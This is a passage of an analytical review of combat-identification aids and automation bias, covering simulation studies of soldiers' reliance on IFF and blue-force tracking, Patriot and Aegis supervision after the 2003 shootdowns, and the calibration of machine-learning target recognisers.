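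The table shows what happens to the figures the aid labels "unknown" if the soldier follows this rule. It assumes the usual two bell curves of equal width and a soldier whose d′ by eye alone is 2.

| Cost of shooting a friend, relative to sparing an enemy | Threshold | "Unknown" enemies he shoots | "Unknown" friends he shoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 95% | 38% |
| 4 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 71% | 7% |
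| 100 | 25 | 27% | 0.5% |

If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are treated as equally bad, the best possible soldier shoots more than a third of the friends who fail to answer. No army would want that, but it results from treating the errors as equally bad, not from how he uses the aid. Knowing that 80% of unknowns are enemies is therefore not enough for him to decide whether to fire. He also needs to know how much worse one error is than the other, which in practice he has to infer from his orders and rules of engagement. Since there are four enemies for each friend among the unknowns, he should fire on an "unknown" reply alone only if shooting a friend is less than four times as bad as sparing an enemy.

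Instructions also have to specify which percentage they mean. Suppose an interrogator that gets an answer from 75% of friends is used among 100 friends and 100 enemies. It reports "unknown" for 25 friends and all 100 enemies, so 80% of its unknowns are enemies, which is the figure the soldier needs. If 300 more friends arrive, only half of the unknowns are enemies. With the ten-to-one weighting of errors, the threshold for firing rises from 2.5 to 10. A display that showed a fixed reliability for the device would not reflect this change. To do so, it would need an estimate of who else was in the area. An instruction would be more useful if it named the features a soldier must see before he fires.

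### Response bias as a measure of reliance

Researchers can calculate a person's criterion from the share of enemies he shoots, H, and the share of friends he shoots, F. The usual measure of response bias is

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

It is zero when the criterion lies midway between the two curves, negative when the soldier is more inclined to shoot, and positive when he is more inclined to hold fire. The best value is ln(threshold) ÷ d′. With a d′ of 2, this is −0.69 for a threshold of 0.25 and +0.46 for one of 2.5.

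In an experiment, the researchers set the mix of targets and the payoffs, so they can compute the best bias and compare it with a participant's actual bias. A participant whose bias after "unknown" is further towards shooting than the best value is relying on the reply too much, and one whose bias is less far towards shooting is relying on it too little.

This comparison works only if volunteers accept the experimenters' payoffs, and they may not. In pilot studies at the Toronto laboratory, volunteers worried so much about shooting friends that the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress stopping the enemy. A safer test compares the same person with and without the aid. If half of all targets are enemies, but 80% of those the aid labels "unknown" are, then an "unknown" should cut the person's threshold to a quarter of its value without the aid, however they weigh the two errors. For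 a d′ of 2, that is a shift of 0.69 in c, compared with no shift for someone who ignores the aid.

### What disclosure changed

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 participants do a simulated identification task with and without the aid. Each participant used the aid at different levels of reliability, but the experimenters told only half of them the level. Response bias followed the aid's reliability more closely in the informed group. This is desirable, since a more reliable "unknown" response justifies a larger shift in bias.

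Bryant reports that the uninformed participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. This is unsurprising, because a shooter would have to keep count of how many unknowns turned out to be friends. People do learn something from experience, however. In Knocton (2020), a thesis on finding underwater mines with recognition software, the number of false alarms significantly affected the response bias of participants who had not been told the software's false-alarm rate.

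Wang and colleagues also asked participants how reliable they believed the aid was and how much they trusted its replies. Belief correlated with trust, and trust correlated with reliance on the replies, but belief did not correlate with reliance. The researchers concluded that trust is an intermediate step between belief and reliance. On this view, a soldier may know the correct percentage and still not act on it because he doesn't trust the device.

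The sample is too small to establish this. With 24 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If belief correlated 0.5 with trust, trust correlated 0.5 with reliance, and belief worked only through trust, belief and reliance would correlate 0.25. A study of this size would detect that correlation only about one time in five. The lack of a significant correlation between belief and reliance is therefore expected under the theory, but a small study would often produce the same result if belief had a modest direct effect. The correlations also do not show the direction of influence, since people who have got used to relying on an aid may come to say they trust it.

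The team's next experiment gives a further reason to doubt that trust largely determines reliance. It tested whether simulated aids differ from real prototypes in ways that matter, by varying how the user activated the aid and what form its reply took. These changes affected how much participants trusted the replies but generally not how much they relied on them. Bryant suggests only that the change in trust may later influence use.

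He also writes that disclosure led to "appropriate" reliance, a stronger claim than saying it improved reliance. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research outside the military suggesting that people usually shift their criterion in the direction the aid indicates, but by less than they should.

Adjusting the criterion too little may not add many errors. Suppose a soldier has a d′ of 2, an "unknown" reply means enemy 80% of the time, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If he leaves his criterion at the midpoint, he is wrong about 15.9% of the unknowns. The full shift reduces this to about 11.2%, and half the shift reduces it to about 12.3%. Half the adjustment therefore brings about three-quarters of the benefit, so disclosure could be well worthwhile even if soldiers made only part of the adjustment.

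### Putting reliability on the display

If the aid's reliability changes during a patrol, a spoken briefing given beforehand goes out of date. The Toronto team therefore developed ways to show the aid's reliability alongside its reply. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson published this work in 2011. One design used a graphical symbol that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another used a continuous gauge that showed reliability as a proportion. The experimenters also compared an integrated format, which combined the target's identity and the aid's reliability, with one that showed them separately.

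Bryant reports that, in one comparison, participants were better at telling friends from enemies with the degrading symbol. In the other, they relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability appeared together. He gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much a redesign would help.

The advantage of the integrated format is plausible because a soldier who has three seconds to look at a target has little time to consult a separate gauge, and a dimmed "unknown" warns him where he is already looking. The Patriot's screen, by contrast, showed the speed on another tab. But the dimming is useful only if the underlying reliability estimate is accurate. If the software has no information that an allied column without transponders has entered the area, the "unknown" will stay bright.

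### A rifle interrogator against a map

Reliability can also mean how current the information is. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested this in the modified video game they had used to study uncertain uniforms and weapons. Their 24 volunteers were staff and students at the laboratory and people from local universities. Each played a soldier guarding a checkpoint and was told that enemy fighters who got past would attack an orphanage. Figures crossed the scene one at a time, and the volunteers could tell friends from enemies by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the rifle was raised.

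Every volunteer did the task under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they had no aid. In another, they had an interrogator. They could point the rifle at a figure and press a key, and a light on the rifle turned blue if the figure was a friend. In the third, they could call up a hand-held map with a blue dot for each friendly soldier. Both aids worked perfectly. All the volunteers used the interrogator consistently and looked at the map regularly.

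Both aids reduced both errors. Bryant and Smith plot the average rates but don't state them. Estimates calculated from their test statistics suggest that each aid cut the share of friends shot by roughly 8 percentage points and raised the share of enemies shot by roughly 10. Differences between the conditions accounted for about 25% of the relevant variation in shootings of friends (a partial eta squared of 0.25) and 56% in shootings of enemies, which are large effects by the conventions of psychology. The interrogator and the map did not differ significantly on either error.

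This is good evidence that an accurate aid can reduce friendly fire without letting more enemies through, which a stricter criterion alone cannot do.

### Ten seconds late

For a second experiment, Bryant and Smith recruited 24 volunteers and discarded one person's data for poor performance. All the volunteers had the map, which was current in the first and last of four rounds and 10 seconds behind in the second and third. They did not know about the delay in the second round but were warned about it before the third.

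The delay added roughly 18 percentage points to the share of friends shot, an estimate again calculated from the test statistics (partial eta squared 0.32). The volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies in every round. The warning made no detectable difference.

The late map probably made moving friends look like enemies, while enemies looked the same as before. A friend walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 metres in 10 seconds, so his dot is 14 metres behind him. The volunteer sees a figure where the map shows nobody, as he would if the figure were an enemy. This would also explain why response bias shifted strongly towards shooting.

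Bryant and Smith describe positive values of c as a tendency to shoot, although their printed formula makes those values negative. The results support their description, because the volunteers shot many more friends while still shooting nearly all the enemies. The analysis found no significant fall in sensitivity (d′), but that is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. If the share of enemies shot is constant and the share of friends shot rises, d′ must fall. Estimates of d′ are also very noisy when many volunteers score near 0% or 100%.

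An 18-point rise is more than twice the 8-point benefit of the current map in the first experiment, so a late map may be worse than none. But the two experiments used different groups of volunteers, and the second had no round without an aid. The results show that a map with this fault is much riskier than one without it. They do not show that a map is riskier than an interrogator, because neither experiment included an interrogator that failed.

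The warning may have failed here, although disclosure had helped Wang's participants, because a delay is harder to correct for than a known error rate. Someone given a percentage knows how much weight to give a reply. Someone warned of a delay has to work out where each dot would be by now, or wait 10 seconds to see whether one catches up with the figure, who may have gone by then. The instructions had also stressed speed. Participants could still have ignored the map, and if the late map really was worse than none, continuing to use it was misuse.

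This explanation is less certain because the warned round always followed the unwarned one. The volunteers may have carried over a habit of trusting the map, or may have noticed the delay before anyone mentioned it. Tiredness is unlikely to be the cause, because friendly fire fell back to about its original level in the last round. To test the warning properly, an experimenter would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers from the start.

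### Boxes in the rifle sight

The same group later studied automatic target detection, in which software marks possible targets in the soldier's view. In the set-up described in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the participant stood among screens with a modified rifle, and yellow boxes in the sight marked some of the figures. The researchers told participants how reliable the aid was, usually between 50% and 100%, and how likely it was to detect a soldier or a civilian.

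The second piece of information matters because a box does not show whose side a figure is on. Suppose the software marks 90% of 100 friends and 60% of 100 enemies. Then 90 of the 150 marked figures are friends (60%), while 40 of the 50 unmarked figures are enemies (80%). A soldier who knows this can treat a missing box much like an "unknown" reply. Without that knowledge, the soldier might assume a box means an enemy, which would be wrong for 60% of the marked figures.

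Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that participants who knew the software's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Participants also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. In the example above, following the bias is sensible up to a point, but Motherboard gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether participants gave the boxes the right weight. Better detection also does not necessarily mean better identification, because a soldier who notices more figures also notices more friends and has to identify each of them correctly.

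Professionals shift their criterion too. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) gave 12 expert analysts radar images in which recognition software had marked some items. When the software was more reliable, the analysts found more of the real targets but also made more false alarms. Setter and colleagues concluded that the software's reliability had changed the analysts' criterion but not their ability to tell targets from other objects. If shooters behaved the same way, a more reliable aid could lead them to shoot more friends as well as more enemies.

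Jamieson was optimistic about what the rifle studies showed, telling Motherboard that the technology "doesn't have to be perfect" and that designers could put effort into communicating its reliability instead. It is less clear how reliable an aid has to be. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews found that aids interfere rather than help below about 70% reliability. He cautions that this figure is an average over very different tasks and needs further study before anyone applies it to finding and identifying targets.

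Kogler's results support that caution. His weaker aid helped even though it identified only 60% of friends. Whether it fell below the 70% threshold depends on whether one measures reliability on friends alone or on all the aid's replies. An ideal user would have no such threshold, because he could give a poor aid little weight.

### From the laboratory to combat

The Canadian team intended to test its findings in the field but dropped the plan. Bryant explains that organizers of military exercises were reluctant to change the exercises enough to allow a controlled comparison. He looked into one exercise at a Florida air base in July 2008, but it did not measure the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who make many of those decisions, were helping to run the exercise and so contributed no data.

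The evidence comes mostly from small groups playing a simple game. Wang's comparison of 12 informed and 12 uninformed participants is big enough to show a large effect but too small to measure it precisely. In Bryant and Smith's game, friends and enemies walked the same paths in equal numbers, no civilians appeared, and nobody shot back. Bryant and Smith expect many of the effects to be weaker or different under operational conditions.

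Fear and expectation would also change the threshold. In another experiment from the project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village in four blocks of 12 encounters. When the instructions before a block described a general threat, the reservists reported more enemies and were slightly more likely to call a friend or neutral hostile (a marginal effect), but they were not significantly better at recognizing real enemies. Expecting more enemies is a good reason to lower the threshold if the threat is real, but if the intelligence is wrong, the soldier will be too ready to shoot even before he questions a target, and each "unknown" reply will make him more likely to shoot.

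The biggest difference between the experiments and combat is that the experimenters knew the aid's reliability, because they had programmed it. In combat somebody has to estimate it, usually from few confirmed cases. Suppose a unit has identified 20 figures that came up as "unknown", and 16 were enemies. The best estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. If shooting a friend is treated as ten times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 7.8. At the lower value a soldier should fire on the "unknown" reply alone, whereas at the upper value he needs strong visual evidence first.

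Collecting more cases would narrow the interval only if the aid's true reliability stayed the same in the meantime. Reliability changes whenever allies arrive, batteries run down or the enemy withdraws, and for recognition software it also changes with the scene. Hollands told Motherboard that his group planned field trials with real weapons and real detection algorithms. The group would have to measure reliability in those trials before it could tell soldiers how reliable the aid was.

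## 2004–2024: Research on supervising automated air defence

While a soldier with a rifle interrogator decides about each target himself, a Patriot operator mostly watches software make the decisions and has to notice the rare wrong one. More than ten years before the 2003 shootdowns, psychologists studying cockpit automation had found that people do this kind of monitoring badly, and the US Army's researchers knew their work.

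### How people miss the errors of a steady aid

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks on a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and manually moved fuel between tanks. For the third task, software monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range, which happened sixteen times in every ten-minute block. When the software missed one of these malfunctions, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

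One group's software had constant reliability. For half of this group it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for the other half it caught 9 (56%). A second group's software switched between those two levels every ten minutes, so it was equally reliable on average. In the first ten-minute block, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's misses they caught. In each of the 11 later blocks, the constant group caught significantly fewer. The switching group was catching more than 80% after the fourth block. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the switching group, although the two had been about equally good at the task by hand.

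The researchers attribute this to people forming an early opinion of a device that always behaves the same way, then no longer revising it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) added a condition in which watching the gauges was the only task. People then caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. People can evidently watch a gauge, but they neglect it when they have other work and the software seems to be working well.

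Some of this neglect is sensible. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, and a busy person should spend less time checking a good aid than a bad one. The neglect is harder to defend among participants whose software missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, since they did no better than those whose software missed two. But that comparison was within one group of a small experiment, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In later experiments on a similar task, realistically high reliability did severely impair people's monitoring, which also worsened as they gained experience with the system.

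The gauge software failed silently, whereas the Patriot software in 2003 gave a false label. A false label ought to be easier to catch, because the operator can see it and question it. On the other hand, the participants faced a failure at least every five minutes or so, while a Patriot crew might go for months without one.

### When the software decides

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend or make a decision. After the program failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to build up a picture of where they are to work out a route, but not to read one from the program. Giving people more control over the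 decision reduced the loss of situation awareness. For an air-defence crew with a minute or less to decide, such a delay can make a correction too late to be useful.

Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 studies of how automation affects the people using it. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and the level is how much of each stage the software does. The more of the task the software did, the better people performed in routine conditions and the lighter their workload. But their situation awareness was worse, and so was their performance when the software failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These problems were most likely once software went beyond analysing information and began to choose the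 action.

In a Patriot battery, that boundary lies between labelling a track and proposing to shoot at it. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a symbol marking a track as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery is formally just a label but leaves the crew little to decide.

Greg Jamieson, who had led the Toronto rifle studies, doubted that the effect carries over to skilled work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning had gone further in an earlier exchange, questioning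 whether anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system.

Neither side has direct evidence about air defence. The 18 studies included very few professionals in realistic settings, while simulator studies with experts are expensive and usually small, so they can miss a moderate effect. Patriot crews probably fall between the laboratory volunteers and the expert reactor operators. They were professionals, but in 2003 many had little experience and narrow training, which may have made them more like the volunteers. The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. In most laboratory studies the software stops or gives a plainly wrong output, whereas the software that labelled the Tornado as a missile did what its programmers had intended.

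### What a second check is worth

Armies put a person over an automated aid as a second check. The value of this check depends on how often the person makes up his own mind. If the aid errs in a share *a* of cases, the operator errs in a share *p* of the cases he judges for himself, and he simply copies the aid in a share *c*, then

share of cases in which both err = a × (c + (1 − c) × p)

If the aid and the operator each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both err in 0.25% of cases. If the operator copies the aid half the time and judges independently otherwise, both err in 2.6% of cases, more than ten times as often.

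| How often the operator copies the aid | Cases in which both err | Share of the aid's errors he catches |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.25% | 95% |
| 10% of the time | 0.7% | 86% |
| 25% of the time | 1.4% | 71% |
| 50% of the time | 2.6% | 48% |
| 90% of the time | 4.5% | 10% |

Making the operator more accurate does little to reduce errors if he keeps copying the aid. An operator who copies it half the time and errs in only 1% of his own judgements is still wrong in 2.5% of cases. Getting him to copy it only a quarter of the time, without improving his own accuracy, lowers the figure to 1.4%.

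The same arithmetic applies to Patriot's 2003 rate, roughly estimated at one false engagement in a million sightings. A fully independent operator who errs 5% of the time would reduce that to one in 20 million, but if the same operator copied the system's identification half the time, the rate would fall only to one in 1.9 million.

An operator who relies on the same evidence as the aid can also make the same errors without copying it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), investigators later traced the false missile track that led to the loss of the Navy jet to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If so, anyone checking that track against the radar's data would have been relying on the same faulty evidence.

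A second check also prevents some successful interceptions. Suppose the battery fires only if the aid and the operator both identify the target as a missile, and each mistakes 5% of real missiles for something harmless. The battery would miss 5% of missiles with the aid alone, 9.75% with an independent operator, and 7.4% with an operator who copies the aid half the time. The operator's independence helps prevent fratricide, but it also nearly doubles the number of missed missiles unless his evidence is good enough to bring his own error rate well below 5%.

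### Hawley and the Patriot crews

John Hawley, the Army psychologist whom General Vane asked about the crews' vigilance, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His 2017 essay, a personal account of that work, explains how the Army came to rely on a mode that it had originally instructed crews not to use.

Patriot can engage targets in two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An inattentive operator may therefore let a missile through in semi-automatic mode, or let the battery shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

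A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard did not have to distinguish airliners from bombers, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many kinds of aircraft fly and tracks are more ambiguous. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software handled unusual situations unreliably.

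In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because people cannot control each step of an engagement with a ballistic missile. The war left the Army very confident in this mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and it then reduced both the crews' training and their level of experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied the research on automation to air defence and warned against this course, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

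This is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, but a warning that operators will eventually miss some of a system's errors is quite likely to come true. Hawley says that people in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, but very weak at predicting when they will occur and how many there will be.

Hawley criticised the use of drills to measure readiness. Before 2003, a crew qualified for duty by carrying out set procedures correctly. This practice makes crews faster in situations their trainers have foreseen, but it helps little when a track's behaviour doesn't match its symbol. In Hawley's view, drilled operators, like the software, do well on familiar cases and fail on unfamiliar ones. If he is right, the operators' check on the software is weakest in the unfamiliar cases, where the battery needs it.

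Vane described the problem of vigilance as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Real engagements are also too rare for operators to learn much from them. About 60 batteries made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, so most of them made none. Operators therefore have to gain their expertise in training, but according to Hawley, the Army's routine personnel practices move them to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

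Hawley set out three conditions for using such systems prudently. Users must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. Operators need long, hands-on training built around difficult cases. Developers need to test prototypes with expert users and change the design in response, instead of fixing the requirements at the start and testing the finished product when it is too late to change much.

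According to Hawley, the Army had met the first requirement and part of the second by 2017. It accepted that Patriot is not always right and added oversight to engagement decisions. Training now included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors showed trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a label. But the Army had not made training substantially longer, kept operators in their posts long enough, or adopted the new approaches to crew training that researchers recommended. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no rates for these incidents, so readers cannot tell how much the changes helped.

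He is also less hopeful about training than his recommendations suggest. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that reliable supervision of a complex one may be "an unreasonable performance expectation". The Army never compared how drilled crews and crews trained on hard cases handled the same false tracks, so his case for better training relies on general research into expertise and his own long observation.

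### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them without a human command. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the two systems to show how an organization can encourage or discourage automation bias. The table summarizes the study's comparison of the systems' functions.

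| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | By hand, or by rules for IFF queries, identities and false tracks that the crew can switch on separately | By hand, or automatically |
| Picking out threats for a person to engage | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| Firing unless a person halts it | "Auto-Special", for threats within set parameters | Automatic mode, for threats within set parameters |

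Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy used similar machines in very different ways, with the Army building in a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human. A 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and crews learned by rote to trust the system. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training material also warned that IFF equipment may malfunction and made the crew responsible for the result.

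The descriptions of the two services are convincing, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of doctrine, because the missions and crews also differ. Patriot crews in 2003 were there to stop ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, while a cruiser also has to deal with aircraft and boats that may approach for several minutes. Two soldiers sit at a Patriot battery's consoles, while a cruiser has a team of specialists. Having more people could make an Aegis crew more careful even under the Army's rules, and a Patriot crew would have too few people to follow the Navy's rules.

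Patriot and Aegis also differ more in their technology than the table suggests. Hawley mainly criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. An Aegis crew, by contrast, can switch on separate rules for separate tasks. The Navy may have kept people more involved partly because Aegis made this easier.

Patriot's false engagements in 2003 and the shootdown by the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988 are a poor basis for comparing the two systems, because they came from different wars and nobody has counted how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system could have fired at by mistake. Kahn and colleagues point out that *Vincennes* shot down an airliner despite the Navy's emphasis on human judgement. They overstate the evidence when they say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, since its sensors recorded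 a climb and a civilian-series transponder code but not the aircraft's type. A month after their study appeared, another Aegis cruiser shot down a friendly jet.

Their evidence on doctrine is also old, and includes a Patriot manual from 1987 and a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after *Vincennes*. The Navy manual advises sending other units to look at a contact that does not answer IFF, but adds that if time is short "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that instruction under pressure would treat "unknown" as hostile, much as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. The Navy's preference for human decisions therefore protects friendly forces only when there is time to investigate.

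To isolate the effect of doctrine, researchers would have to randomly assign comparable crews to the Army's or the Navy's rules and show them all the same missiles, friendly aircraft and false tracks in the same simulator. They would also have to vary the warning time, since the better set of rules could well be different with one minute of warning than with five.

### What each remedy costs in seconds

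In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a class presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) roughly estimates how long one engagement takes. Detecting a launch takes about 20 seconds. Verifying the launch, predicting the impact point and identifying the target take another 10 to 60 seconds, and choosing a launcher and loading the data takes 20. The total is 50 to 100 seconds before a missile leaves the launcher. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for only three to four minutes, and the longer-range Al Hussein for six to seven.

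Suppose several Al Samouds arrive together after a three-minute flight, and the interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach them (an assumed figure). Detection, launch preparation and the interceptor's flight take 80 of the 180 seconds, leaving 100 for identification. A crew checking the missiles one after another can check ten if each takes 10 seconds, but only one if each takes 60.

| Remedy | Extra time while missiles are coming | Other cost or weakness |
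|---|---|---|
| An operator approves every engagement | 10 to 60 seconds per track | He may copy the label anyway |
| Better displays | None, and possibly a saving | Redesign is expensive, and the data may share the label's error |
| Independent information | Almost none if it is already on the screen, much longer by voice | Links can fail or fill up |
| Harder training | None | Longer courses and longer postings |
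| Narrower conditions for automatic fire | None for tracks that meet them, 10 to 60 seconds for the rest | An unfamiliar missile may not meet them |

The navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris gives some support for more manual control, since people with more say in the decision lost less situation awareness. But a person can approve an engagement without examining it. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Bertuccelli had reported a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. Hawley supports this for the Navy jet, but the British inquiry describes the people who shot down the Tornado as deciding to fire. The human approval that many people recommend was therefore probably already in place in the Tornado case.

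After the loss of the Navy jet, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements in wartime, imposed an extreme form of manual control. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, so they needed its specific permission for every shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little may supervise it so closely during a large attack that it cannot keep up.

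Better displays take up none of a crew's time once they are installed, and showing speed and height next to the label would be worthwhile just to save the crew from searching other tabs. They would help most in cases like the *Vincennes*, where the sensors were right but people misread them. They might help less against a false track created by interference, because the displayed speed could be as false as the label. But Alpha Battery's crew examined the flight data and did not fire, so the data may have held a clue.

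Independent information addresses the problem shown by the arithmetic of the second check. For an aircraft, this could be a schedule of returning flights or a track that an AWACS has followed since take-off. For a supposed ballistic missile, it could be whether any other kind of sensor saw a launch. A crew can check this evidence in a few seconds if it is on the screen before the alarm, but requesting it by radio, as the crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to, may use up most of the available minute, so communications equipment is itself a safeguard against fratricide.

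Training takes no time from an engagement and may save some, since an expert knows which figure to look at first. The gauge experiments suggest that one cheap method is to make errors in training so frequent and unpredictable that crews never get used to trusting the label. Instructors could also insert false tracks into quiet duty shifts, but a crew might then mistake a real missile for an exercise, and the hesitation could lose more lives than the false tracks save. The effects of training also fade, and trained operators leave, so a service that moves its operators every couple of years would have to pay for training continually.

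Narrowing the conditions for automatic fire depends least on operators' vigilance, because it removes some errors before an operator sees them. The British inquiry wanted this after the loss of the Tornado. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would still have allowed an immediate response to those missiles. The risk is that an enemy fires a missile that intelligence has not predicted. The crew would then have 10 to 60 seconds to make a decision that the software would otherwise have made at once.

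This remedy and independent information should therefore probably come first, supported by displays and training, with manual approval for tracks outside the conditions for automatic operation. Commanders could also widen those conditions if a large attack began, but everyone would then have to know which setting was in force. In the 2003 war, commanders wanted a second look at each target after the loss of the Tornado, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. According to Hawley, the officer whose order to ready the launchers led to the loss of the Navy jet either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode.

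## 2017–2026: Target recognition by machine learning

In 2003, a Patriot battery classified a Tornado jet as a missile using rules that engineers had written, so investigators could read those rules and judge them too broad. A machine-learning recogniser derives its rules from labelled examples and stores them as millions of numbers, which nobody can read in the same way. The Pentagon adopted this technique in 2017 with Project Maven, which first used it to find objects such as vehicles in drone video.

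### From pixels to a confidence score

An image reaches the software as a grid of brightness values. The recogniser, usually a neural network, passes the grid through many layers of simple arithmetic. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later ones to combinations such as a row of wheels or a turret on a hull, although nobody programs them to look for these parts. The last layer produces one score for each label the network knows. A standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

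confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

If a network with three labels scores an image 5 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "empty ground", raising e to the power of each score gives 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The network's confidence in "tank" is then 148.4 ÷ (148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 94%.

Engineers train the network by running it on labelled images, while a program repeatedly adjusts the stored numbers so that the correct label gets a larger share. They then measure the network's accuracy on images they held back from training.

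Because the shares must add up to 100%, a type of vehicle that was not in the training images still gets one of the known labels, sometimes with a high share. Confidence also depends on the size of the scores. If all three scores in the example double, to 10, 4 and 2, the label is still "tank" but the confidence rises from 94% to 99.7%. Training can keep raising the scores even after the labels are right, because it rewards higher confidence in correct answers. Engineers can compensate by dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on the held-back images, but the correction is only reliable for images like those.

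Even a correct label may not show whether a tank is friendly or hostile, because both sides may use the same type, as they did in the Gulf War.

### When the scene changes

Accuracy on images held back from training predicts accuracy in the field only if the images in the field look similar. Snow can hide a vehicle's tracks and weaken the contrast between its hull and the ground. A missile launcher's wheels and cab are visible from the side, but from above it looks like a plain rectangle. A thermal camera shows a warm engine as a bright patch, which an ordinary camera does not record. A new type of vehicle, or an old one with extra armour welded on, may share few features with those in the training images.

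Images of a target lose detail as range increases. A tank seven metres long is 70 pixels long when each pixel spans 10 centimetres of ground, but only 14 when each spans 50 centimetres. At the coarser resolution, the tank covers one twenty-fifth as many pixels, and the wheels that distinguished it from a truck may have blurred together.

A network can also learn features unrelated to the vehicle. If most of the training pictures of launchers come from one desert test range, sand may raise the score for "launcher". Testing on held-back pictures from the same range would not expose this, because sand would be associated with launchers there too. An enemy may also try to deceive a recogniser, which can add errors that tests without an opponent do not measure.

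A recogniser can have high overall accuracy and still fail badly in some conditions. Suppose it is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in snow, and 5% of the test images show snow while the rest show clear weather. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 95%, but a unit using it in snow could expect it to be right only 30% of the time.

Testing every combination of conditions separately requires many labelled images. Four kinds of weather, three viewing angles, three ranges, two sensors and five vehicle types make 360 combinations. With 100 images of each, testers would need 36,000 images. Even then, a measured accuracy of 90% in one combination would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

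### Wrong labels and wrong confidence

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration and accuracy can fail separately. A recogniser that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence makes many errors, but the user can see that its labels are unreliable. If it reports 90% confidence, it makes the same errors and the user has no warning of them. A recogniser that is right 95% of the time but reports 70% confidence may lead the user to discard good labels.

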